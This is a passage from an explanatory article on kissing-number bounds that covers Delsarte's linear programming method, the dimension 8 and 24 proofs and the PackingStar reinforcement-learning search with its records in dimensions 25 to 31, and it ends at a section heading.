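Dimensions 5, 6 and 7 are open. The best known arrangements have 40, 72 and 126 spheres, and Takhanov and Yun note that mathematicians had arrangements of these sizes in the nineteenth century or earlier. Nobody has found larger ones or proved that none exist. The upper bounds are 44, 77 and 134. In dimension 5, the lower bound of 40 dates from 1873, and only the upper bound has improved since then. The web page *Kissing number in dimension 5* traces the upper bound from 48 in 1963 to 46 in 1979 and 44 in 2009.

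### Scoring every pair

In 1972, Philippe Delsarte, a Belgian mathematician at the Philips research laboratory, found the method behind the proofs for dimensions 8 and 24 while working on error-correcting codes. The method adds up a score for every pair of spheres, counted in both orders, and for each sphere paired with itself, as does Musin's later proof for three dimensions.

The score f(t) is a polynomial in the cosine t between the two spheres, and it has to meet two conditions:

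- f(t) is never positive for t from −1 to 1/2, the cosines that two different spheres may have.
- When f is written in the form below, f₀ is positive and none of the other coefficients is negative.

$$f(t) = f_0 + f_1P_1(t) + f_2P_2(t) + \dots + f_dP_d(t)$$

Here the P's are the Gegenbauer polynomials for dimension n, scaled so that each equals 1 at t = 1. The first two are

$$P_1(t) = t, \qquad P_2(t) = \frac{nt^2-1}{n-1}.$$

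What makes them useful is that the sum of any one of them over all pairs is never negative, wherever the points lie on the sphere. For P₁ this is easy to see, because the sum of all the inner products is the squared length of one vector:

$$\sum_{i,j} x_i\cdot x_j = \|x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_N\|^2 \ge 0.$$

Isaac Schoenberg proved it for the rest.

Now suppose that N spheres touch the central one. Each sphere paired with itself has cosine 1 and scores f(1), while every other pair scores zero or less. The total is therefore at most N·f(1). But the total is also at least f₀N², because the constant f₀ counts once for each of the N² pairs and the other terms cannot bring the sum down. Putting these together gives

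$$f_0N^2 \le \text{total} \le N f(1), \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \le \frac{f(1)}{f_0}.$$

This completes the proof, which takes only a few lines in *New upper bounds for average kissing numbers* (Bockhaus and Glazyrin, 2026). The hard part is finding a good polynomial. With f₀ fixed at 1, we minimize f(1) under conditions that are linear in the coefficients. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, hence the name "linear programming bound". Any polynomial that meets the two conditions gives a valid bound, however it was found.

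### Why 240 is the limit in dimension 8

For dimension 8, Levenshtein, Odlyzko and Sloane used a polynomial that Zong Chuanming (宗传明), in *几何之美 3* ("The beauty of geometry 3"), writes out in full:

$$f(t) = \frac{320}{3}(t+1)\left(t+\tfrac12\right)^2t^2\left(t-\tfrac12\right).$$

For t between −1 and 1/2, the factor t + 1 and the squares are zero or more, and t − 1/2 is zero or less. So f(t) is zero or less, and the first condition holds.

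For the second condition, Zong lists the coefficients. Rescaled so that each P equals 1 at t = 1, they give

$$f = 1 + 8P_1 + 25P_2 + 52P_3 + 66.5P_4 + 60P_5 + 27.5P_6.$$

All of them are positive and f₀ is 1. There is also a direct way to check f₀. It is the average score when one point stays fixed and the other ranges evenly over the sphere, because all the other terms average to zero. Multiplied out, the polynomial is

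$$f(t) = \frac{320}{3}\left(t^6 + \tfrac32t^5 + \tfrac14t^4 - \tfrac38t^3 - \tfrac18t^2\right).$$

In eight dimensions t², t⁴ and t⁶ average 1/8, 3/80 and 1/64, and odd powers average zero. The average score is therefore

$$\frac{320}{3}\left(\frac1{64} + \frac{3}{320} - \frac1{64}\right) = 1.$$

It remains to work out the score of a sphere with itself:

$$f(1) = \frac{320}{3}\cdot 2\cdot\frac94\cdot 1\cdot\frac12 = 240.$$

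So N² ≤ 240N, and no more than 240 spheres fit.

The shortest vectors of the E₈ lattice, a very symmetric grid of points in eight dimensions, form an arrangement of 240. Of these, 112 have two entries equal to 1 or −1 and six zeros. The other 128 have every entry equal to 1/2 or −1/2, with an even number of minus signs. All 240 have length √2, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them is −1, −1/2, 0 or 1/2.

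Those four cosines are exactly the values at which f is zero. For 240 spheres to reach the limit, f cannot be negative for any pair of different spheres, so it must be zero at every cosine that occurs. The factors for −1/2 and 0 are squared because the graph of f has to touch zero there without crossing it. Someone who already knows the arrangement can work out the polynomial from it, apart from the constant in front.

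The proof for dimension 24 works the same way. In the Leech lattice, the cosines between different shortest vectors are −1, −1/2, −1/4, 0, 1/4 and 1/2, and the polynomial is

$$f(t) = \frac{1490944}{15}(t+1)\left(t+\tfrac12\right)^2\left(t+\tfrac14\right)^2t^2\left(t-\tfrac14\right)^2\left(t-\tfrac12\right).$$

Its average is again 1, none of its coefficients is negative, and f(1) is 196,560. Cohn and Elkies credit Levenshtein with finding these proofs independently of Odlyzko and Sloane. According to Zong, later work showed that the best arrangements in dimensions 8 and 24 are unique, apart from rotations and mirror images. In three dimensions, there is more than one best arrangement, even apart from rotations and mirror images.

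### Thirteen, twenty-five and Musin's repair

In three dimensions the method narrowly fails. Take, for example,

$$f(t) = (t+1)^2\left(t+\tfrac25\right)^2\left(t-\tfrac12\right).$$

This polynomial meets both conditions, with f(1) = 98/25 and f₀ = 22/75. The bound is their ratio, 147/11 or about 13.36, which rules out 14 balls but not 13. Better polynomials lower the bound slightly, but not below 13. In *New upper bounds for kissing numbers from semidefinite programming* (2008), Bachoc and Vallentin list 13 as the best linear programming bound in three dimensions.

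No polynomial can give a bound of exactly 12. It would have to vanish at the cosine of every angle that can occur between two of the twelve balls. Because the balls can roll around on the central one, those cosines take a continuous range of values, and a polynomial that vanishes at all of them is zero everywhere. A bound of 12.9 would also have been enough, but no polynomial gives that either.

In four dimensions, linear programming gives an upper bound of 25, while the known arrangement has 24 spheres. Zong writes that for nearly half a century nobody could tell whether the answer was 24 or 25. The web page *kissing number* credits Musin with lowering the bound to 24 in 2003 by refining Delsarte's method.

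The refinement is the one he also used in three dimensions: the score may be positive for two spheres on nearly opposite sides of the central one, which relaxes Delsarte's first condition. In four dimensions his polynomial is

$$f = 1 + 2P_1 + 6.12P_2 + 3.484P_3 + 5.12P_4 + 1.05P_9.$$

Since f₀ is 1 and no coefficient is negative, the total over all pairs is still at least N². Two different spheres have a positive score only when their cosine is below about −0.608, that is, when the second lies within about 52.6 degrees of the point opposite the first.

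Up to six spheres fit in that region, compared with four in three dimensions. The table gives the highest possible total score for one sphere paired with itself and with each sphere in the region.

| Spheres near the opposite point | Largest possible sum for one sphere |
|---|---|
| None | 18.774 |
| One, directly opposite | 24.48 |
| Two, each 30 degrees from the opposite point | 24.864 |
| Three to six | Below 24.864 |

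Spheres outside the region can only lower these sums. The total is therefore less than 25N, so N is less than 25. Most of the difficulty is in the last row of the table, because the spheres can sit in the region in infinitely many ways. Zong calls the technique exceptionally complicated, although its core is still Delsarte's.

### Three spheres at a time

Delsarte's method compares spheres in pairs, so it misses restrictions that involve three spheres at once. For example, if spheres A and B are close together, and so are B and C, then A and C cannot be on opposite sides of the central sphere. Bachoc and Vallentin used such restrictions by scoring triples. Their conditions apply to whole matrices instead of single coefficients, so the optimization problem is a semidefinite program. In three dimensions it gives an upper bound of 12, where Delsarte's linear program gives 13.

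Higher-degree polynomials give better bounds, but the computations quickly become enormous. Leijenhorst and de Laat (2022), in *Solving clustered low-rank semidefinite programs arising from polynomial optimization*, wrote software that did the largest earlier computation 28 times faster. This let them raise the degree from 32 to 40 and improve the upper bounds in dimensions 11 through 23. They also got bounds of about 12.354 in dimension 3 and 24.047 in dimension 4, which round down to the right answers because the number of spheres must be whole. They left out the last step of a rigorous proof, a check on rounding errors that they describe as standard, because their aim was to demonstrate the software's speed.

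More computing power alone is unlikely to settle dimension 5. Raising the degree from 32 to 40 lowered the bound there from 44.981 to 44.970, and the bound would have to fall below 41 to prove that 40 is the maximum. Another obstacle is that 40 spheres fit in several different ways, and a proof that reached exactly 40 would have to be consistent with all of them. Takhanov and Yun mention recent examples by Ferenc Szöllősi and by Cohn and Rajagopal.

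### The gaps in dimensions 25 to 31

Henry Cohn's *Table of kissing number bounds* (2024), the standard reference for these records, lists the best bounds for dimensions 1 to 48. Bockhaus and Glazyrin use his upper bounds through dimension 30 but print each one doubled, because their problem needs twice the number. The table below gives the undoubled upper bounds beside the lower bounds that Ma and colleagues report for PackingStar.

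| Dimension | PackingStar's lower bound | Upper bound | Upper bound divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 197,056 | 265,006 | 1.3 |
| 26 | 198,550 | 367,775 | 1.9 |
| 27 | 200,044 | 522,212 | 2.6 |
| 28 | 204,520 | 752,292 | 3.7 |
| 29 | 209,496 | 1,075,991 | 5.1 |
| 30 | 220,440 | 1,537,707 | 7.0 |
| 31 | 238,350 | 3,162,316 | 13.3 |

The upper bound for dimension 31 is the one Lin lists for dimension 32. It is valid in both because every arrangement in dimension 31 also fits in dimension 32. A bound computed specifically for dimension 31 should be lower. The upper bounds grow by a factor of about 1.4 per dimension, so that bound would be near 2.2 million, or about nine times the lower bound.

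Lin credits the upper bounds for dimensions 32 to 39 to Leijenhorst and de Laat. The figures for dimensions 25 to 30 probably come from the same method, although their 2022 paper gives results only up to dimension 23.

The bounds are closest in dimension 25, where they are still 67,950 spheres apart. PackingStar raised the lower bound there by 8. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 197,580 spheres in dimension 25 and 201,567 in dimension 27, which are 524 and 1,523 more than PackingStar's. These increases are larger, but they hardly change the ratios in the table. None of this work changes the upper bounds.

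It is unclear whether the lower or the upper bound is further from the true kissing number. The lower bound rises by only 21 percent from dimension 24 to dimension 31, while the upper bound grows almost eightfold from dimension 24 to dimension 30. One reason to suspect that the lower bounds are too low is the larger increase just above dimension 8, the other exceptional dimension. The best known arrangement grows from 240 spheres in dimension 8 to 306 in dimension 9, an increase of more than a quarter, whereas the increase from dimension 24 to 25 is so far about half a percent. This is only an analogy, and the Leech lattice may be harder to improve on with one extra dimension.

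### OpenAI's result for high dimensions

AI has also produced a different kind of upper bound. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that an unreleased model had proved new upper bounds on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. The model also exponentially improved the bounds on the size of binary codes, with similar results for high-dimensional spherical codes. A spherical code is a set of points on a sphere separated by at least a given angle, so a kissing configuration is a spherical code with a minimum angle of 60 degrees.

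The announcement names no particular dimension, and there is a mathematical reason to expect none. Murtagh, in *OpenAI cracks the hidden math that keeps your texts from turning to gibberish*, a *Scientific American* article from September 2026, describes the packing result as breaking a 48-year-old barrier. That fits a bound from 1978 by Levenshtein and Grigory Kabatiansky. They proved that the share of n-dimensional space that equal spheres can fill is at most

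$$2^{-0.599n(1+o(1))}.$$

The term o(1) stands for a correction that shrinks towards zero as n grows. The formula doesn't specify the correction's size in any given dimension, and its effect can be large. Without it, the formula for n = 24 would limit the share of space filled to about 0.000047, but spheres centred on the points of the Leech lattice fill about 0.0019, roughly 41 times as much.

Improving a bound of this type means proving that it falls faster as the dimension increases. That is a major result about very high dimensions, but it doesn't give a number for dimension 25 in Cohn's table. Consistent with this, Lin still took all the upper bounds for dimensions 32 to 39 from Leijenhorst and de Laat on 22 October, almost three months after the announcement.

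## How does PackingStar search for arrangements?

The PackingStar paper has ten authors from Peking University, the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science and Fudan University. Ma Chengdong conceived and led the project, and Théo Tao Zhaowei interpreted the geometry of the arrangements.

PackingStar uses reinforcement learning, in which a program makes a series of choices and receives a numerical reward based on how well they turned out. Over many attempts, the program adjusts how it chooses so that the reward tends to rise. In PackingStar, each attempt is a game for two cooperating players. The Filler adds spheres, the Corrector takes some away, and the reward depends on the number of spheres.

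### A table instead of coordinates

PackingStar stores an arrangement as a Gram matrix, the table of cosines between every pair of spheres. For the six coins around a central one, the table is:

| Coin | 0° | 60° | 120° | 180° | 240° | 300° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| 60° | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 |
| 120° | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |
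| 180° | −1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| 240° | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 300° | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The diagonal entries are 1 because each coin makes an angle of zero with itself. Turning the whole ring of coins changes their coordinates but not this table. The table contains only three different cosines besides the 1s, whereas a coordinate can be any real number. Ma and colleagues chose the table because large kissing configurations often have only a few different cosines, and because coordinates lead to numerical errors in high dimensions. According to Simon Wang's slides in Peking University's video, the team tried coordinates first, but accumulated errors made those attempts fail beyond eight dimensions.

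Not every table of permitted cosines describes real spheres. Suppose that coins A and B have cosine 1/2, B and C also have cosine 1/2, and A and C have cosine −1. Then A and C are opposite each other, yet both are only 60 degrees from B, which is impossible. The contradiction shows up in the squared length of a − b + c, where a, b and c are the points for the three coins:

$$\|a-b+c\|^2 = 3 - 2\cdot\tfrac12 - 2\cdot\tfrac12 + 2\cdot(-1) = -1.$$

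A squared length cannot be negative. A table is positive semidefinite if no weighted sum of its points has a negative squared length when calculated from the table.

The table for a kissing configuration in n dimensions must also have rank at most n, where the rank is the number of dimensions the points span. For example, when three spheres touch one another and the central sphere, the cosine for each pair is 1/2. Their table has rank 3, so this arrangement is possible in ordinary space but not in the plane. Any symmetric, positive semidefinite table with rank at most n, 1s on the diagonal and no other entry above 1/2 comes from a kissing configuration in n dimensions.

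### Finding the recurring cosines

Before a game starts, the team runs a simulation to get the list of cosines the Filler can choose from. Unlike the game, the simulation uses coordinates. In n dimensions, it takes n − 1 spheres already in place and solves for a new sphere that touches all of them. There are at most two solutions, one on each side. The simulation uses a tree search to choose which candidates to keep, and the team records the cosines until their frequencies settle on a short list.

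In the plane, each new coin has to touch one existing coin. Starting from a single coin at 0 degrees, the search adds coins at 60 and 300 degrees, then at 120 and 240, and finally at 180. The resulting list of cosines is 1/2, −1/2 and −1.

A short list makes the search manageable but may exclude good arrangements. In three dimensions, the simulation always adds a ball that touches two others, so it would never produce the icosahedral arrangement, in which no outer balls touch. Missing it would not matter, because the cannonball arrangement also has 12 balls. But the search could miss the maximum in a dimension where only a loose arrangement reaches it. Ma and colleagues can relax the restriction by applying the list to only some entries and only requiring the others to be at most 1/2.

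They can also add their own conditions. For the records in dimensions 25 to 31, PackingStar searched the shortest vectors of the Leech lattice for sets of about 500 points to use in a known type of construction. An early version of the paper described the system as trained "without any human-designed priors", which is hard to reconcile with a search inside the Leech lattice.

### How the Filler adds a sphere

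Suppose the table already contains the coins at 0 and 60 degrees. To add a coin, the Filler picks its cosines a and b with those two. The new point must have length 1, which in this case means

$$\tfrac43\left(a^2 - ab + b^2\right) = 1.$$

With three cosines on the list there are nine possible pairs, and four of them satisfy the equation:

| Cosine with the coin at 0° | Cosine with the coin at 60° | Position of the new coin |
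|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 1/2 | 120° |
| −1 | −1/2 | 180° |
| −1/2 | −1 | 240° |
| 1/2 | −1/2 | 300° |

These are the four missing coins. If the Filler adds the one at 120 degrees and then the one at 180, the cosine between them must be 1/2. That value is on the list, so the new row is valid. Once the Filler has added all four, no other row satisfies the conditions, and the game ends with six coins.

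In n dimensions, the first n spheres must each point in a direction that the earlier ones do not already span. They form what Ma and colleagues call the core. For every later sphere, the Filler chooses n cosines, one with each sphere in the core, and computes the rest. If G₀ is the table for the core and g is the column of chosen cosines, the length condition is

$$g^{\mathsf T}G_0^{-1}g = 1.$$

Even with a list of six cosines, there are 6¹³, or about 13 billion, possible columns in dimension 13 before the conditions rule any out.

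The Filler therefore uses tree search, a method that treats each possible sequence of additions as a path through a branching tree. It keeps records only for the branches it has tried and gives each of them the score

$$\frac{Q}{N+1} + \tau\sqrt{\frac{\log(N_0+1)}{N+1}}.$$

Here N is the number of times the Filler has tried the branch, and Q is the total of the results from those tries. N₀ is the number of times the Filler has visited the point where the branch begins, and τ is a constant. The first term is larger for branches that have led to many spheres, and the second is larger for branches with few visits. The same formula applies to an untried branch, with Q and N equal to zero.

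At the end of a path, the Filler adds permitted spheres at random until no more fit. It does this several times and keeps the largest result, because one unlucky choice can make a promising start look bad. The Filler has no neural network. It trains by updating the records after each game, so later searches spend more time on the better branches.

### Recognizing a bad start

Some early choices limit how many coins can be added later. Suppose the list also contains 0, and the first two coins are 90 degrees apart. The length condition becomes a² + b² = 1, which allows only two more coins, at 180 and 270 degrees, so the game ends with four coins whatever the Filler does next.

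To recognize such starts, PackingStar computes a label from number theory once the core is complete. Every possible core of one arrangement has the same label, provided that all the cosines are fractions. Part of the label comes from the determinant of the core's table, ignoring square factors. For two coins with cosine c, the determinant is 1 − c², which is 3/4 for coins 60 or 120 degrees apart and 1 for coins 90 degrees apart. Since 3/4 is not the square of a fraction, no arrangement of coins with only fractional cosines can contain both kinds of pair.

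The Filler records the average result and the spread for each label. If many games with the same label have ended with similarly few spheres, it stops exploring new starts with that label. This saves a lot of repeated work, but it could discard a label that only rarely leads to a large arrangement.

### How the Corrector removes spheres

When no more spheres fit, the Corrector deletes some of them. It is a neural network with 35.5 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It takes each sphere's cosines with the core as input and outputs, for each sphere outside the core, a probability of keeping it. The Corrector keeps or deletes these spheres at random according to those probabilities, and the Filler then tries to fill the space with more spheres than before. The core always stays, so the Corrector could not fix the arrangement with two coins at right angles.

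The order of the rows makes no difference to the arrangement. Ma and colleagues built the network so that renumbering the spheres outside the core does not change any sphere's probability.

The researchers train the Corrector with proximal policy optimization, a policy gradient method. Policy gradient methods make choices more likely if they led to a better result than expected, and this version limits how much one update can change the probabilities. In the general description of the game, both players share one reward, the number of spheres at the end. In the detailed training procedure, the Corrector's reward after each round is proportional to the gain or loss in spheres. The two rewards are nearly equivalent, because the gains and losses add up to the difference in spheres between the first filling and the last.

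The idea for the Corrector reportedly came from work in dimension 14. According to Simon Wang's summary of a publicity video, the Filler alone got stuck at around eight or nine dimensions, and for more than half a year the team could not reproduce the known arrangement of 1,932 spheres in dimension 14. Then a mathematician on the team deleted a few spheres by hand, and the system reproduced the arrangement. An experiment in the paper is consistent with this second-hand account.

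In that experiment, Ma and colleagues ran PackingStar with and without the Corrector on nine problems. Without it, the number of spheres often rose quickly and then levelled off below what the full system reached. Dimension 14 had one of the largest differences. However, they compared the two versions by number of games, and a game with the Corrector includes extra rounds of filling, so some of the advantage may come from more computing per game.

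### Reusing good pieces

After a game, PackingStar splits the finished table into blocks. It counts how often each cosine occurs in each row and groups the spheres with matching counts. It then repeats the count inside each group until the group no longer splits.

The six coins in a complete ring stay in one group, because every row contains the same cosines the same number of times. If one coin is missing, the other five split into three groups: the two beside the gap, the next two along, and the one opposite the gap.

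Each group can serve as the starting table for another game, usually in the number of dimensions that the group spans. The team can also change the dimension or the list of cosines, so the search on one problem can start from a pattern found in another. According to Simon Wang's slides, an odd fragment from the 200th experiment led to the record in dimension 25.

### A result that anyone can check

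A game produces a finished table of cosines, which can be checked without trusting the neural network or knowing how it was trained. A standard factorization turns the table into coordinates, and a short program can then confirm that every point has length 1 and that no cosine is too large. If all the entries are fractions, the check can be exact.

Ma and colleagues write that their main configurations and the code for checking them are in a public GitHub repository. An outsider, Simon Wang, had an AI system make charts from some of the data. The charts show that an arrangement in dimension 12 and another in dimension 13 have the correct rank.

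Such a check proves only a lower bound. In an early version of the paper, Ma and colleagues list as a limitation that PackingStar "cannot provide optimality proofs" for its new configurations. A later version includes optimality proofs for four generalized configurations, but these come from separate calculations with linear and semidefinite programming. Each proof compares a configuration only with others that use the same three cosines.

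Ma and colleagues call a configuration "extremal" when no further sphere fits using only the cosines on the list. An extremal configuration is not necessarily the largest possible, though the word may suggest it. For example, four coins at right angles are extremal if the list is −1, −1/2, 0 and 1/2.

### Computing cost and missing details

Nobody has published how much computing the searches took in total. Wang Chun reports that the team ran jobs on the scale of a thousand GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and that a job could resume from a saved point after an interruption. Software improvements made the search several times faster and saved more than 100,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running a thousand GPUs for more than four days.

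The saving alone is not enough to calculate the total hours used. If all of it came from a threefold speed-up, 100,000 hours saved would mean about 50,000 hours used. With a fivefold speed-up, it would mean 25,000. Ma and colleagues describe how they divided the work among many machines, but their account of the method doesn't include the number of GPUs or the running time.

The early versions of the paper also left implementation details to the supplementary material of "a future version". A later version has a long supplement with step-by-step procedures for both players, the design of the Corrector's network and the method for splitting tables. Many settings still appear only as symbols, including the number of correction rounds per game, the number of random fillings and the thresholds for abandoning a label. The data and code statement includes a promise to provide the configurations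 and the checking code, but no mention of the search code.

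## What did PackingStar add in dimensions 25 to 31?

PackingStar raised the lower bound in all seven dimensions from 25 to 31. The old records were those of Kallal, Kan and Wang, whose 2016 preprint appeared in a journal in 2017. Ma and colleagues list both sets of numbers:

| Dimension | Old record | PackingStar's record | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 197,048 | 197,056 | 8 |
| 26 | 198,512 | 198,550 | 38 |
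| 27 | 199,976 | 200,044 | 68 |
| 28 | 204,368 | 204,520 | 152 |
| 29 | 208,272 | 209,496 | 1,224 |
| 30 | 219,984 | 220,440 | 456 |
| 31 | 232,874 | 238,350 | 5,476 |

The gain is about 0.004 percent in dimension 25, or one extra sphere for every 24,631 already there, and about 2.35 percent in dimension 31. The gains do not grow steadily, since dimension 29 gained more than dimension 30.

### Leaning vectors out of the Leech lattice

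All seven arrangements start from the 196,560 shortest vectors of the Leech lattice, which use the first 24 coordinates and have 0 in the others. Takhanov and Yun credit the method for adding to them, which they call Leech lifting, to a 2011 paper by Henry Cohn, Yang Jiao, Abhinav Kumar and Salvatore Torquato on the rigidity of spherical codes. Kallal, Kan and Wang later found larger sets of vectors to use in it. The method has four steps:

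1. Select a set of Leech vectors in which every cosine is at most 1/4. The only larger cosine between different Leech vectors is 1/2, so this simply means that no two of the selected spheres touch.
2. Replace each selected vector by two or three copies that lean into the extra dimensions in different directions.
3. Do the same with further sets that have no vectors in common, giving each set its own directions.
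4. Add a small kissing configuration that lies entirely in the extra dimensions.

A leaning copy of a vector u has the form

$$\left(\sqrt{\tfrac23}\,u,\ \sqrt{\tfrac13}\,t\right),$$

where t is a direction in the extra dimensions. The squares of the two factors add up to 1, so the copy still touches the central sphere. The cosine between two copies is two thirds of the cosine between the original vectors plus one third of the cosine between the leaning directions.

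Any two leaning directions must be at least 60 degrees apart, so together they form a kissing configuration of their own. Directions in the same set must be at least 120 degrees apart, so a set can have at most three, and three must form an equilateral triangle. The table gives the largest cosine for each kind of pair.

| Pair of spheres | Largest possible cosine |
|---|---|
| Two copies of one vector | 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1/2) = 1/2 |
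| Two vectors from one set, leaning the same way | 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/2 |
| Two vectors from one set, leaning different ways | 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × (−1/2) = 0 |
| Two vectors from different sets | 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2 |
| A leaning copy and a Leech vector left in place | √(2/3) × 1/2 ≈ 0.41 |

None of these exceeds 1/2, so the spheres do not overlap. The second row shows why the first step has a limit of 1/4. Two touching Leech spheres that leaned the same way would have a cosine of 2/3.

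The small configuration in the last step is at right angles to every Leech vector left in place, so only the leaning copies could be too close to it. They are far enough away if each of its vectors is at least 30 degrees from every leaning direction.

### The arithmetic in three dimensions

Dimension 25 has one extra coordinate and therefore only two leaning directions, up and down. PackingStar found a set of 496 suitable vectors. Each gives way to two copies, so the total rises by one for every vector in the set:

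$$196{,}560 + 496 = 197{,}056.$$

There is no small configuration here. The only candidates are the two poles, at the ends of the new axis. Their cosine with the nearest leaning copies would be √(1/3), or about 0.577, which is above the limit of 0.5.

In dimension 26 the extra dimensions form a plane, and the best set of leaning directions is a ring of six, spaced 60 degrees apart. The directions 0, 120 and 240 degrees make one triangle, and 60, 180 and 300 make another. Two sets of 496 vectors can each use one triangle. Three vectors replace each vector in these sets, for a net gain of two per original vector. A second ring of six, turned by 30 degrees, fits between the leaning directions and serves as the small configuration. The total is 196,560 + 4 × 496 + 6 = 198,550.

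Dimension 31 has seven extra coordinates. The centres of the 126 spheres in the best known arrangement in dimension 7 form a symmetric pattern known as the E₇ root system. PackingStar's arrangement divides them into 42 equilateral triangles, one for each of 42 sets of 496 Leech vectors. Each set adds 2 × 496 spheres, and a second copy of the 126 goes into the extra dimensions:

$$196{,}560 + 84\times 496 + 126 = 238{,}350.$$

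Even here, 175,728 of the Leech lattice's vectors stay in place, while the 20,832 in the 42 sets become 62,496.

### Sets of 496 instead of 488

PackingStar improved the old records in two ways, first by finding larger sets of vectors in which no two touch. Kallal, Kan and Wang had reached 488 vectors. Ma and colleagues used PackingStar to generate many different sets of that size, and one was unusually symmetric. Part of it belonged to an optimal 16-dimensional configuration for the stricter cosine limit of 1/4. PackingStar broke up this set, restarted the search from that part, and reached 496 vectors.

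The sets of 496 vectors differ in detail but have the same overall structure. Each consists of 28 groups of 16 vectors, with every group confined to 8 dimensions, and one group of 48 that spans all 24 (28 × 16 + 48 = 496). Each group has twice as many vectors as dimensions, which fits Ma and colleagues' description of the groups as symmetric frames, presumably opposite pairs of vectors along perpendicular axes.

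Yang and colleagues independently checked five of these sets, taken from PackingStar's public data. Two separate programs compared all 122,760 pairs of vectors in each set and found that no two spheres touched. Nobody seems to have proved that 496 is the maximum. PackingStar's search allowed only the cosines −1, −1/4, 0 and 1/4 within a set. Leech lifting also permits −1/2, so the search would have missed any larger set containing that cosine.

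### Better ways of combining them

PackingStar also improved how the sets fit together. The old records in dimensions 25 to 30 are all 196,560 plus a multiple of 488, such as 196,560 + 4 × 488 in dimension 26. Those records therefore did not include the small configurations in the extra dimensions. PackingStar's arrangements include them from dimension 26 upwards. In dimensions 29 and 31, PackingStar also made more copies of the selected vectors.

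The multiple of the set size rose from 24 to 26 in dimension 29 and from 75 to 84 in dimension 31, so each gain can be divided into parts.

| Dimension | From larger sets | From more copies | From the small configuration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 26 | 32 | 0 | 6 | 38 |
| 27 | 56 | 0 | 12 | 68 |
| 28 | 128 | 0 | 24 | 152 |
| 29 | 192 | 992 | 40 | 1,224 |
| 30 | 384 | 0 | 72 | 456 |
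| 31 | 886 | 4,464 | 126 | 5,476 |

The large gains in dimensions 29 and 31 come mostly from the extra copies. In dimension 31, the larger sets add more than 75 × 8 = 600, because the old record was 286 short of 75 × 488. Some of the 2016 sets there were presumably smaller than 488.

When the sets are equal in size, the multiple is the number of leaning directions minus the number of sets that use them. For a given number of directions, fewer sets give a larger multiple, and using as many triangles as possible gives the fewest sets. PackingStar reached the best multiple for its number of directions in every dimension except 27, where it divided 12 directions into two triangles and three opposite pairs. That makes five sets and a multiple of 7.

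Four triangles are possible. If the 12 directions are the vectors with two entries equal to 1 or −1 and one equal to 0, they divide as follows.

| Triangle | First direction | Second direction | Third direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | (−1, 0, −1) | (0, −1, 1) |
| B | (1, −1, 0) | (−1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, −1) |
| C | (−1, −1, 0) | (1, 0, −1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| D | (−1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (0, −1, −1) |

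The three directions in each row add up to zero, so they are 120 degrees apart. Yang and colleagues use this grouping with four of PackingStar's sets and get 196,560 + 8 × 496 + 12 = 200,540 spheres, which is 496 more than PackingStar's record. The grouping can be found with pencil and paper, but PackingStar's arrangement does not use it.

### Did the system work without human priors?

The early claim that PackingStar worked "without any human-designed priors" is wrong on any ordinary reading for the seven records in dimensions 25 to 31. A prior here is knowledge that people build into a program before it starts to learn.

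Ma and colleagues confined the search for larger sets to Leech vectors, which gave the system the best possible arrangement in 24 dimensions. The limit of 1/4 on the cosines was also a human choice, and it makes sense only because of the lifting formula from 2011. The search started at 488 vectors, the size that Kallal, Kan and Wang had reached. The system had to find a larger set, with no two vectors touching, from a list that mathematicians have had since the 1960s.

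The sentence is easier to defend if it refers only to training. The Filler and the Corrector could have learned without examples of good human play while still working within a space that people had defined. But a reader would naturally take "any" to include the lattice too.

It is less clear whether PackingStar or a person found the better combinations. In the main text, Ma and colleagues write that PackingStar searched over ways of assembling the pieces and found the division into 42 triangles. But in the author contributions, they credit one team member with "practical insights", particularly for the construction in dimension 31. The additional copies and the small configuration account for 4,590 of the 5,476 extra spheres there, so much of PackingStar's largest gain may have come from a human idea.

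A later version describes the work as "human-AI collaborative mathematical discovery", which fits these seven records much better. The system still contributed by searching for sets of 496. People had known the template for years, and the best published size had been 488 since 2016.

### The conjecture about dimension 25

Ma and colleagues conjectured that their arrangement of 197,056 spheres in dimension 25 might be optimal. The best known upper bound is far higher, so they had no prospect of proving it. In September 2026, Takhanov and Yun disproved the conjecture with an arrangement of 197,058.

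Their argument needs no computer search. It keeps PackingStar's set of 496 vectors and changes only how far the copies lean. Think of the original 24 dimensions as the plane of the equator and the 25th coordinate as height. At height h, a copy of u is

$$\left(\sqrt{1-h^2}\,u,\ \pm h\right).$$

PackingStar's copies have height √(1/3), which puts them about 35.3 degrees above or below the equator. The upper copies are only 54.7 degrees from the north pole, less than the 60-degree minimum, so no sphere fits at the pole. The two copies of each vector are 70.5 degrees apart, 10.5 degrees more than the minimum.

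Takhanov and Yun lower the upper copies and raise the lower ones until each is 30 degrees from the equator, at height 1/2. The two copies of a vector are now exactly 60 degrees apart, and each is exactly 60 degrees from the nearer pole. Both poles are free. Two different vectors at the same height have a cosine of at most

$$\tfrac34\times\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac7{16},$$

so they do not overlap either. The copies also stay clear of the Leech vectors on the equator, because their cosine with those is at most √3/4, or about 0.43. The new total is

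$$(196{,}560 - 496) + 2\times 496 + 2 = 197{,}058.$$

No other height works. Any lower and the two copies of a vector overlap, and any higher and they overlap the poles.

The height of √(1/3) probably came from the general template. In the dimensions that use triangles, where a vector has three copies, that height is the only one that works. With two copies, every height from 1/2 to √(1/3) is allowed. The same change would have raised the old record, which used 488 vectors and stood for almost a decade, by two, to 197,050.

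### Small gains in the other six dimensions

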